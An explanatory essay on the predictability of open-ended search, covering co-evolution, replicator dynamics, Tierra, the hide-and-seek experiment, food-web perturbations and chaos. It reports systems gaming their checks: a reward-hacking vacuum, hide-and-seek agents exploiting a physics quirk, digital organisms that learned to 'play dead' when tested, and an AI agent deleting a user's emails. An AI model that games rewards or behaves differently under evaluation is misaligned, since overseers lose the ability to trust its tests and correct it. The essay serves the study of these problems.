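# Predictability of open-ended search: co-evolution, chaos, exaptation, path dependence and the regularities that remain

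## Open-ended search and what predicting it could mean

Open-ended search is any process that keeps generating new and varied products without a fixed final objective. The standard example is biological evolution, which started from something like a single bacterial cell, produced every plant, animal and microbe now alive, and shows no clear sign of running out of new forms after several billion years. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe it as a single run of an algorithm that never seems to finish. Science, technology and art are similar, and researchers have spent decades trying to build software that is open-ended too. How well anyone can predict what such a process will produce is a separate question from how to build one, and the answer depends heavily on what "predict" means.

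Open-ended search differs from directed search, in which someone states an objective in advance and an algorithm optimizes towards it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) makes this distinction and classes most machine learning as directed. An engineer who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. A forecaster of directed search can predict that the result will probably score well on the stated objective. This prediction is fairly weak, because a result can score well in unintended ways. In one of the paper's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might discover that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. Forecasters of open-ended search can predict even less, because it usually applies only a very general pressure, such as "survive and reproduce", which countless different products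 satisfy.

### How an evolutionary search works

Most of the evidence about open-ended search comes from natural or digital evolution. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2019) identifies three processes that every evolutionary system must contain in some form.

The first process turns a code, the genotype, into a working individual. The genotype is DNA in an organism and a string of instructions in a digital creature. The individual's form and behaviour are its phenotype. The second process, selection, determines which phenotypes reproduce, based on a measure of success called fitness. In a directed evolutionary algorithm, a programmer defines fitness, for instance as the distance a simulated robot walks. In nature, where no one sets the measure, an organism's fitness is how well it survives and reproduces in the surroundings it meets. The third process is reproduction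 with variation. Offspring inherit the parent's genotype with small changes, such as mutations, and the cycle starts again.

The step from genotype to phenotype already makes forecasting difficult. Taylor writes it, in slightly different symbols, as p = M(g; a, b), where p is the phenotype, g the genotype, a the physical surroundings and b the influence of other organisms. The function M also depends on the fixed laws of the world being modelled. The same genotype can therefore produce different phenotypes when the organisms around it differ, and a small change to the genotype sometimes produces a large change in the phenotype. A forecaster with a complete list of possible mutations would still not know which phenotypes they lead to.

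Digital ecosystems show the cycle on a small scale. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, self-copying programs compete in shared computer memory. Ray wrote the first replicator by hand and set no goal beyond survival and copying. Parasites then evolved, followed by hyperparasites that preyed on them. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a similar system whose inhabitants are language-model agents, again with no objective set in advance.

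A third example, which prompted the 2020 paper, is an AI that designs AI algorithms. Automated methods were already searching for neural network designs and learning rules by then, and Ecoffet and colleagues saw a search that runs its own research programme as the logical end point. Such a search would have to be open-ended, as human research is, because nobody can tell early on which ideas will succeed. The AI community was unsure about deep neural networks for many years, for example. The idea seemed much less strange by 2026, when *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) listed open-ended methods at work in program synthesis, scientific discovery, robotics and the generation of game worlds, many of them built on language models.

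### The claim and the counterclaim

Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether anyone could constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They gave a reason for doubt and a reason for hope.

The doubt is that open-ended searches are complex systems, and that several features of such systems push the products far from the initial conditions, meaning everything fixed before the search starts. The paper lists six:

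- co-evolution, in which each party's success depends on others that are also changing
- chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially
- emergence, in which parts interact to give behaviour not apparent from the parts alone
- exaptation, in which a trait takes on a function other than the one it was selected for
- path dependence, in which the order of earlier events matters to the outcome
- "Nth-order effects", which reach their target through a chain of intermediate steps

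Because of co-evolution, chaos, exaptation and path dependence, even a subtle change to the initial conditions of an open-ended search might have qualitative effects that nobody could predict. The hope is that higher-level regularities may still "form predictable and exploitable attractors".

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from many different starting points. The simplest case is a marble in a bowl. Wherever on the rim it is released, it rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. Its path depends on the push it got and is tedious to compute, but a forecaster can predict where it will stop without knowing the push. Someone can also move the resting place by tilting or reshaping the bowl, without controlling the path. If the bowl has two hollows, the forecaster needs to know only which side of the ridge the marble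 starts on.

Both halves of the 2020 passage are conjectures ("may seem intractable", "there may be"), and they are compatible because they concern different levels of description. An open-ended search could hardly have an attractor at the level of its individual products, since a search that settled on one product, or on a fixed cycle of them, would no longer be open-ended. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how much time a network spends in successive repeating patterns, with longer cycles weighted more, and tests it on simulated networks of 100 on-off switches with randomly chosen rules. In the long run, a network scores zero if it settles into a single attractor or if it produces endless novelty and never returns to anything. Networks that keep moving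 between several persistent patterns score high. The paper presents this as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness, and the measure applies to a set of switches fixed beforehand, which evolution does not have. Still, it suggests looking for the attractors of a search that never settles in coarse features that persist or recur while the details keep changing.

### Four targets and two starting points

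Suppose a laboratory puts the same strain of bacteria into 20 flasks, adds a little antibiotic to each and lets the bacteria evolve for a year. A forecaster could try to predict at least four different things.

| Target | Example | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact product | Which DNA sequence will be the most common in flask 7? | The sequence itself |
| The kind of product | Will the bacteria in flask 7 pump the drug out, or break it down? | The class into which the winner falls |
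| A statistic of the process | How much faster will the average cell divide? | A measured number |
| The probability distribution over outcomes | In what share of flasks will resistance evolve? | Frequencies over many runs |

Biologists already divide the subject in roughly this way. *Towards evolutionary predictions*, a review of forecasts in medicine, agriculture, biotechnology and conservation, distinguishes predictions of which genotype will dominate from predictions of a population's fitness or probability of extinction. It sorts all these predictions by scope, time scale and precision.

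Failure to predict one target is only weak evidence that the others are unpredictable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system. An observer with limited computing power cannot predict the system's exact state far in the future, but can learn how often it visits each region, which gives a usable probability distribution. The limit on computing power matters because it can make a deterministic process look random. Anyone who has the secret seed of a good pseudorandom number generator can predict its output exactly, but the output looks random to anyone else with limited computing power.

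Coarser targets are generally easier to predict, but a forecast can be so coarse that it is almost useless, such as "something in the flask will survive." The 2020 claim mostly concerns the second target, because Ecoffet and colleagues worried about qualitative effects and whether those are safe. A proof that nobody can predict exact DNA sequences, or the exact text of an evolved program, would not answer their question. The fourth target is hard to check because checking a distribution takes many runs. The flasks provide 20 runs, but life on Earth provides only one, which is why Stephen Jay Gould's idea of replaying life's tape had to be a thought experiment.

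Forecasts also differ in their starting point. A forecast from the start uses only the initial conditions, such as the first strain, the antibiotic and the temperature. A forecast from a later state might use what is in the flask in month six to predict month seven. By then, many of the accidents that made the first forecast hard have already happened, and the forecaster can observe their results. The doubt in the 2020 paper is explicitly about prediction from the start ("a priori"), so it could be right even if month-ahead forecasts do well.

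### Novelty and learnability

The most widely used formal definition of open-endedness includes this second distinction. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that produces a sequence of artifacts and an observer who tries to predict them. The observer's loss, or prediction error, on artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t is ℓ(t, T), and E is the average over the system's randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

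*Novelty*: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

*Learnability*: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, an observer who stops learning at time t will always encounter something harder to predict later, and an observer who has seen more of the history always predicts a given artifact better. Sheth and colleagues use the same two conditions in slightly different notation.

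A repeating signal fails the first condition, novelty. Someone who has watched a light flash red, green and blue for a few rounds can predict every later flash, so nothing harder ever arrives. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a television showing uniform static. The observer can learn that all pixel values are equally likely, but after that every frame is exactly as unpredictable as the last, so static also fails on novelty. (Read strictly, it then fails on learnability too, because further watching no longer helps.) If someone instead keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but learnability fails because the old channels carry no information about the next one. So even a system whose exact output is completely unpredictable may not be open-ended.

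Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. Human experts find novelty in how AlphaZero, a program that improves by playing against itself, plays the board game Go, but a player who already knew the perfect strategy and judged programs by how often they beat it would find none. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a huge space of simulated 3D tasks, counts as open-ended for a human observer over about a month of training, after which novelty starts to level off.

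### Does novelty make a system unpredictable?

Sheth and colleagues conclude from the novelty condition that open-ended AI systems are "intrinsically unpredictable", and that this limits anyone's ability to anticipate harm. They assume that a lower loss corresponds to a higher predicted probability. Novelty then implies that an observer at any time t will give some future artifacts a lower probability than earlier ones.

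This roughly follows for an observer frozen at t. (It does not follow strictly, because a few disastrous predictions can raise the average loss while many good ones raise the average probability.) But it does not show that the system is intrinsically unpredictable. Suppose a system has ℓ(t, T) = T − t, so that the error equals the number of steps ahead. It satisfies both conditions, and the frozen observer's error grows without limit. Yet an observer who keeps watching always predicts the next artifact with an error of 1 and the one ten steps ahead with an error of 10, so forecasting never gets harder for that observer.

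Novelty also doesn't require large errors. If ℓ(t, T) = 0.01 × (1 − 2^−(T − t)), the error rises with every step but never reaches 0.01. That system is open-ended by the definition, yet almost perfectly predictable from the start. Real searches presumably behave very differently, but the definition doesn't imply this, so it has to be shown with evidence from real searches.

The word "intrinsic" also fits poorly with a definition that lets the observer choose the loss. An observer who scores only the kind of product, or only an average, may reach a different verdict from one who scores the exact artifact. Sheth and colleagues' main example, an AI agent that began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first, does not help much either. The user did not foresee the deletions, but the agent was pursuing an assigned task and failed because its working memory was limited.

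A narrower version of the argument is still useful. An assessor who judges a system's safety only once, at time t, is a frozen observer, and novelty means that later products will stray from what the assessor could predict. Sheth and colleagues make this point themselves, and their proposed safeguards rely heavily on continued oversight. Learnability offers modest reassurance, because it guarantees that watching longer improves prediction, but not by how much or whether the improvement comes early enough to act on.

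### Definitions from 2026

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, argue that novelty and learnability are not enough for open-endedness, because an agent can produce novel and learnable behaviour for ever without getting better at anything. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward whose pattern it does not know at first. For each level of average reward, they define a "bit-equivalent", the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach that level. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this quantity, averaged over its rewards so far, grow in proportion to time.

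Even an endless supply of options may not meet this requirement. With ten slot machines, the bit-equivalent can never exceed the information needed to name one of them. Infinitely many machines are still not enough if their payoffs are independent and drawn from the same distribution, because the average then grows at most logarithmically. Zhu and Van Roy describe an environment that does qualify, an endless row of switches that each add a hidden amount to the reward when on. Most of the amounts are negative, but an agent that experiments on a gradually lengthening stretch of the row keeps finding useful switches. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this agent's useful information grows linearly and that no agent can beat a linear rate. The linear growth of this open-ended process can therefore be derived before it starts, although which switches end up on depends on the hidden amounts. The definition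 does not yet cover environments that change or that respond to what the agent did earlier, so it excludes most of biology.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) studies the language that describes a search's products rather than the products themselves. A search changes the space it is searching when it adds a concept that is generative for a family of tasks. By the paper's test, a new concept is generative if it shortens the solutions by more than the length of its own description and makes it feasible to solve some tasks that previously required too many resources.

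That possibility is a problem for forecasters, because three of the four targets above require someone to name the relevant classes, quantities or outcomes beforehand. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to set the loss without knowledge of the system. *TerraLingua* raises the same problem for definitions of open-endedness in general, which require researchers to choose the dimensions of analysis first, although the novelty arrives along dimensions that nobody fully anticipated. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls a process "unprestatable" if nobody can list the possibilities, and merely unpredictable if the possibilities are known but nobody can say which will occur.

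Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, works out when this can happen in a strict mathematical sense. His model has an infinite row of hidden bits and one visible bit. At each step a mechanism may copy a hidden bit into the visible one, so to predict the visible bit, a forecaster needs to know only the hidden bits that the mechanism will select. If it selects them in order, the relevant variables are obvious for all time. Palessandro then lets the mechanism run every possible computer program in parallel and select bit n only when program n halts. Turing proved that no general procedure can decide which programs halt, so no procedure can decide, for every n, whether bit n will ever matter. This is true even though the forecaster has a complete list of the hidden bits and can compute the state at any given step.

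The result depends on the system being infinite. In a finite, fully specified deterministic system, there are only finitely many ways to group the states, and every trajectory eventually repeats, so an exhaustive search could in principle determine which variables will ever matter. A digital ecosystem in a fixed block of memory is such a system if its random number generator is seeded and part of the program. Palessandro acknowledges that the search may still require far more computation than any physically available computer can perform.

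## Co-evolution and knock-on effects

Biologists have often pictured evolution as hill climbing on an imaginary landscape where height stands for fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill until it reaches a peak, so a forecaster with a map of the landscape could say roughly where the population will stop. This picture works fairly well if the environment is mostly physical, because climate and soil tend to change slowly compared with organisms. But much of an organism's environment consists of other organisms, and *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) stresses that these evolve too and can change quickly. The landscape therefore changes as the populations on it evolve. When hares get faster, for example, slow foxes catch less food, and once the foxes have become faster in turn, the hares' speed is worth less than before.

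### Rock, paper, scissors

The replicator equation is the simplest mathematical description of this situation. Suppose a population contains several types, and x_i is the share of type i. Individuals meet at random, and A_ij is the payoff to type i from meeting type j. Then (Ax)_i is the average payoff to type i, x·Ax is the average over the whole population, and the shares change according to

dx_i/dt = x_i[(Ax)_i − x·Ax].

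A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. The payoffs in A are fixed, but each type's fitness depends on the current shares, so it changes as the shares change.

*The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (2021) applies the equation to rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. The average payoff is always zero, because every win is someone else's loss, and the equation becomes

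dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r).

Suppose the population starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Because rock is common, paper spreads and scissors decline. With more paper and fewer scissors around, rock starts to lose more than it wins, so it declines too. Once paper is common enough, scissors win more than they lose and spread, which eventually brings rock back.

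The shares never settle down. The three growth rates (s − p), (r − s) and (p − r) add up to zero, so the product r × p × s stays constant. The product is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal. From any other start it is smaller, and the population circles forever around the closed loop of mixtures with the same product. Each share swings between about 19% and 50% from the 50/25/25 start, and between about 3% and 80% from an 80/10/10 start.

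A forecaster who knows the starting shares exactly can compute every later state, but one who knows them only roughly will slowly lose track of where on the loop the population is, because different loops take different times to complete. The long-run averages are much easier to predict. Rock returns to the same share after each full loop, so its growth rate (s − p) must average zero over the loop, which means that scissors and paper have the same average share. The same is true of every other pair, so each share averages exactly one third on every loop, wherever the population started and even though each type's fitness keeps changing.

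Perfect loops are a special case, however. They require an infinite population, and *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) finds that chance makes finite populations drift outwards, towards states in which one type has nearly taken over. If scissors then die out by chance, paper beats rock and the cycle ends. Small changes to the payoffs also destroy the loops. In *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026), a type's fitness also depends directly on how common it is. Crowding penalises common types, which pulls the population towards the even mixture, while difficulty finding mates penalises rare types, which pushes it outwards. When both penalties have suitable strengths, the population approaches one particular loop, an attractor, from either inside or outside, so the loop it settles on does not depend on its starting shares.

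Larger games keep some of this order. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove a general result for zero-sum games under the replicator equation. If the game has an equilibrium in which every type is present, almost every path comes arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again. If it has no such equilibrium, the types that appear in none of the game's equilibria vanish. So the payoff matrix alone says which types are certain to disappear, although it may say little about when the others will be common. (The path between returns can be complicated. Rock-paper-scissors on a small network of linked populations can be chaotic, as *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) shows.)

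### Arms races, cycles and the Red Queen

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species must keep evolving just to survive against enemies that are evolving too, and that on average their fitness does not improve. This is the Red Queen hypothesis, named after a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Van Valen plotted the share of a group's fossil lineages that survive to each age, using a logarithmic scale for the share, and wanted to explain why the result was a straight line. As *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains, such a line means that old and young lineages have the same risk of extinction in the next interval, so lineages apparently do not get better at surviving as they age. Brockhurst and colleagues note that this "law of constant extinction" is controversial and that other researchers have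 questioned the fossil evidence for it. The broader idea, that conflict between species can drive evolution without any change in the physical environment, has held up much better.

Co-evolution doesn't have to go on for ever. Competitors for the same food often evolve to use different foods, which weakens both the competition and the selection it causes. Brockhurst and colleagues expect perpetual change mainly between enemies, such as hosts and parasites, that put each other under about equally strong selection. They distinguish three forms of this perpetual change.

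- In *fluctuating* co-evolution, parasites adapt to the most common host type, which gives rare host types an advantage until they become common themselves. This resembles rock-paper-scissors, and certain freshwater snails and their parasitic worms are an example.
- *Escalation* is the classic arms race. Both sides evolve along one dimension, such as the toxin of a newt and the resistance of the snake that eats it. An arms race may stop at an equilibrium, end in extinction, or go into reverse when extreme traits become too costly.
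- In a *chase*, the victim gains by becoming different in any of several ways, and the exploiter gains by matching it. Pine cones and the bills of the crossbills that eat their seeds are an example.

Some of these forms of co-evolution are harder to forecast than others. In an arms race, the direction of change is fairly clear, but it is hard to predict when the change will stop. In fluctuating co-evolution, a forecaster can at least expect the type that is most common today to decline. A chase is probably the hardest to forecast, because any new trait that increases the distance between the pursued and its pursuer can succeed.

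The form co-evolution takes may be predictable from the conditions. In one set of experiments that Brockhurst and colleagues review, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved together with a virus that infects it. In nutrient-rich liquid, they began with an arms race, which gave way to fluctuation after prolonged escalation because resistance increasingly reduced the bacterium's fitness. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the pair fluctuated from the start. An experimenter who knows the growth medium can therefore predict something about the kind of dynamics without knowing which mutations will occur.

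Adding a third species makes co-evolution harder to predict. Earlier mathematical models had shown a predator and its prey evolving in regular cycles, over a time scale long enough for new mutations to arise and spread. Dercole, Ferriere and Rinaldi (2010), in *Chaotic Red Queen coevolution in three-species food chains*, added a superpredator that eats the predator and also evolves. The regular cycle often became chaotic if the prey evolved fast enough. In the chaotic regime, nobody can predict the direction and strength of selection beyond a short evolutionary time, and the superpredator is the least predictable of the three species. The traits still rise and fall in a recognisable pattern. In the paper's main example, the swings in the prey's and predator's traits vary only a little in size and timing, while those in the superpredator's vary more.

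### Parasites in Tierra

The replicator equation cannot introduce new types, which open-ended search requires, because a type with a share of zero stays at zero. In Tierra, the digital ecosystem introduced above, new types can arise by mutation. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, explains how a single flipped bit can make a self-copying program produce a parasite as offspring.

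Ray's original program was 80 instructions long. It located its own beginning and end by searching for markers, calculated its length and called a copy procedure in its second half. One possible mutation changes the marker of the copy procedure into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring lacks the copy procedure and can't reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra can run each other's code, though they can't overwrite it, so the short program can reproduce if it finds a neighbour's copy procedure. Where conditions favoured small programs, these parasites had an advantage over their 80-instruction hosts, but only while hosts were common. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copy procedure within reach and died off, and the hosts then recovered. With mutation switched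 off, the two populations cycled much as predators and prey do.

With mutation on, the ecosystem kept changing. Some hosts with 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a new 51-instruction parasite could live on these hosts. Hyperparasites then evolved. Their altered copy procedure did not return control to the parasite that had called it, so the parasite's processor spent the rest of its life copying the hyperparasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a community of close relatives, a condition that favours cooperation. Next, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheaters as short as 27 instructions invaded by sitting between two cooperators and capturing control as it passed between them.

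Each step in this sequence depended on the one before. Cheaters of this kind need cooperators to exploit, and the cooperators arose after the hyperparasites had eliminated the parasites. Nobody could have worked out a cheater's fitness from the original program and the rules for allocating memory and processor time, because that fitness depended on neighbours that did not exist yet.

Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that he "had no idea" Tierra would produce all these types. This is good evidence that the expert who built the system didn't foresee them, but weaker evidence that they were unforeseeable. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, so anyone who had watched a few runs could have predicted them in the next one.

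Longer runs also mixed regularity and accident. Ray could allocate processor time to favour small programs, large programs or neither. In several long runs that favoured neither, programs with lengths in the 80s dominated at first, and then programs of about 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. The timing of this change varied from 178 million instructions in one run to 1.44 billion in another. Even with mutation off, small differences in program size could change the ecology. Hosts of sizes 79 and 80 quickly settled into an exactly repeating cycle, whereas hosts of sizes 79 and 82 cycled for about 4 million instructions and then became chaotic.

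### Hide-and-seek

A later experiment replaced evolution with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, at least three movable boxes, two ramps and some fixed walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The only other reward signal was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents were not directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

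The agents went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early on |
| Building shelters from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into shelters with ramps | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the shelter | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding on top of a box into the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
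| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after ramp locking, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. They missed that the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was not touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it could make the box slide. Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfed" to the shelter. OpenAI admitted in *Emergent tool use*, its public account of the project, that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

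Box surfing was hard to foresee without knowing about the quirk. Once it appeared, locking the boxes was a fairly obvious response, because the hiders had already locked the ramps. A forecaster who updated after each stage would probably have missed box surfing but predicted the locking.

Reaching the ramp-locking stage took a lot of computation. The standard set-up, a neural network with 1.6 million adjustable parameters, needed 34 hours and 31.7 billion simulated time steps. (That is 132 million games, somewhat more than the approximate figures in the table imply.) With much smaller batches of training data, the agents never reached that stage. The sequence of stages was fairly robust if the layout of the rooms and objects varied from game to game. With less variation, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes learned other tricks, such as carrying boxes as shields.

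The score would not have helped a forecaster much, because a flat score can mean that both teams are improving equally or that neither is improving. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues thought that this environment allowed only a bounded set of strategies, probably no more than six. Hide-and-seek is therefore better evidence about how co-evolution produces a series of surprises than about a search that never ends.

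### Effects that pass through third parties

In Tierra, hyperparasites affected the later cooperators by removing a third party, the parasites. This is a higher-order effect. Ecologists have a standard way to calculate such effects, at least near an equilibrium. Let N_i be the abundance of species i, r_i its growth rate when everything is rare, and a_ij the effect of species j on the growth of species i. Then

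dN_i/dt = N_i(r_i + Σ_j a_ij N_j).

If all the species persist at an equilibrium, the bracket must be zero for each of them. In matrix form, r + AN = 0, so N = −A⁻¹r. A lasting change Δr in the growth rates, which ecologists call a press perturbation, therefore changes the equilibrium by −A⁻¹Δr. A contains only the direct effects between species, while its inverse combines the direct and indirect effects.

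Here is a small example. Species 1 harms species 2 with strength 0.8 and species 3 with strength 0.2. Species 2 harms species 3 with strength 0.8. Each species also limits its own growth with strength 1, and the growth rates are 1, 1.3 and 1.1. The equilibrium is then:

- N₁ = 1
- N₂ = 1.3 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.5
- N₃ = 1.1 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5

Now suppose a little extra food raises species 1's growth rate from 1 to 1.1. Species 1 increases to 1.1 and species 2 falls to 0.42. Species 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.544, even though species 1 harms it directly. The direct harm lowers species 3 by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but the decline of species 2, which harms it more strongly, raises it by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064.

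The same calculation gives an exact meaning to "Nth-order effects", the item on the 2020 list. Since each species limits itself with strength 1, we can write A = B − I, where I is the identity matrix and B contains only the effects between different species. Then

−A⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …,

provided that the effects die out along longer chains. B contains the direct effects, B² the effects that pass through one intermediary, B³ those that pass through two, and so on. The series stops at B² in the example, because the longest chain runs from 1 to 2 to 3. In a food web with feedback loops it never stops. Each extra step usually weakens an effect, but the number of possible chains increases quickly with the number of species.

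Forecasting is difficult mainly because effects with opposite signs partly cancel. Suppose that species 1 harms species 3 with strength 0.6 instead of 0.2. Extra food for species 1 still benefits species 3, but only slightly, because the indirect benefit of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 is just larger than the direct harm of 0.6. If either 0.8 is really 0.72, an error of 10%, the product falls to 0.576 and species 3 declines. The ecologist Peter Yodzis drew attention to this indeterminacy in 1988. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, likewise attribute the difficulty of predicting the results of such experiments to uncertainty about the strength and direction of interactions. They recommend that ecologists estimate a range of possible values for each interaction.

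*How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013) tested a version of the inverse-matrix formula on Gatun Lake in Panama, where the peacock bass, a predatory fish, spread after people introduced it. The paper used rough parameters, based mostly on simple scaling rules, to calculate how 12 other groups of organisms should have responded. The predicted direction of change matched what ecologists had observed for nine of the 12. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the method works, since 12 coin tosses would do at least as well about 7% of the time.

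The three wrong predictions all involved counterintuitive changes. The calculation predicted two such changes, increases in the black tern and in a group of small fish that includes the sailfin molly, but both groups declined. It also predicted a decline in the blackbelt cichlid, which unexpectedly increased. The correct predictions included some indirect effects, such as an increase in the prey of the fish that the bass ate. The method therefore handled simple chains of effects well but failed where several effects competed. The test was harsh because the formula is strictly valid only for small disturbances, and the bass caused large ones.

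Better measurements should help, though not every species needs equally precise data. In simulated food webs, Aufderheide and colleagues found that precise data mattered most for long-lived top predators with a varied diet. There may be a limit to what pairwise data can explain. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi, 2026) starts from experiments on stable microbial communities in which as many as 60 to 70% of the species pairs cannot coexist on their own. Its models reproduce this pattern using only pairwise interactions, because other species suppress strong competitors. As the number of species increases, the direct interactions predict poorly which species coexist.

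Parasites can also preserve diversity. Ray put 20 sizes of host programs into Tierra with mutation off, and only the eight smallest survived. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

All these calculations hold the matrix A fixed. That is reasonable for a forecast over a few seasons, but co-evolution changes the entries of A, and a new species adds a row and a column. For example, a matrix of every interaction in the early Tierra community would have had no entries for the cheaters, which evolved later.

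### Interventions that went wrong

Ecoffet and colleagues use two ecological disasters to argue for humility. People released cane toads in Australia in 1935 to control beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did not control the beetles, but they spread widely and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. In Brazil, breeders imported African honeybees to increase honey production. Some escaped in 1957, and their highly defensive hybrid descendants, known as "killer bees", spread as far as the United States.

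Both cases show that people can badly misjudge an intervention, but they are less convincing as examples of long causal chains. The toads failed to control the beetles and poisoned their own predators. Each of these problems arose in a single step, and a trial in an enclosure might have revealed both. The bees' defensiveness was a trait of the bees themselves. These mistakes did so much harm because the animals reproduced and nobody could remove them.

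The digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" are a better illustration of co-evolution, because they adapted to the intervention itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the complication of mutations that make them reproduce faster. He therefore paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent.

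Reproduction rates stayed constant at first, as he intended, and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so the test classed them as harmless. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates continued to rise because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could benefit from the task in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

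Ofria's filter deleted every fast mutant that looked fast in the test, so in effect he selected for speed in the normal environment and slowness in the test. No organism needed to know that it was being tested. A forecaster who thought of the test as a measurement would have missed this, but might well have expected some form of camouflage after thinking of the test as a new predator.

These cases can't show whether interventions in evolving systems usually fail or people mostly remember the failures, because they don't include a count of all the interventions tried. Ecoffet and colleagues write that ecological interventions "often go awry" but give no success rate for biological control (the use of living enemies against pests) or for other deliberate introductions. A useful rate would also have to separate interventions that did harm from those that did nothing. The digital anecdotes are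 even more selective. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, which left out runs that went as planned, and published 32 of the 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They also warn of a bias in the other direction. Once people know how a story ends, they tend to overestimate how easily they could have predicted it, so readers may dismiss surprises that were genuine at the time.

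Ecoffet and colleagues also mention successes, such as the breeding of dogs from wolves and an experiment in which breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Breeders choose the parents again in every generation, so they can see what their last choice did and correct it. Nobody could do this with the toads once they had spread. Ofria, like the breeders, could see his results and make corrections, and his third approach worked after his first two tests had failed.

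## Chaos and the growth of small differences

Co-evolution can become chaotic, as it did in the three-species food chain. A chaotic process follows exact rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Forecasts can still be good for a while, and a short formula gives roughly how long.

### The forecast horizon

Here is a simple chaotic rule. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part of the result, and repeat. Two starting numbers that differ by 0.001 give these sequences:

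| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First start | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Second start | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 |

The gap between the two numbers doubles at every step until, at step 8, one is near the top of the range and the other is near the bottom.

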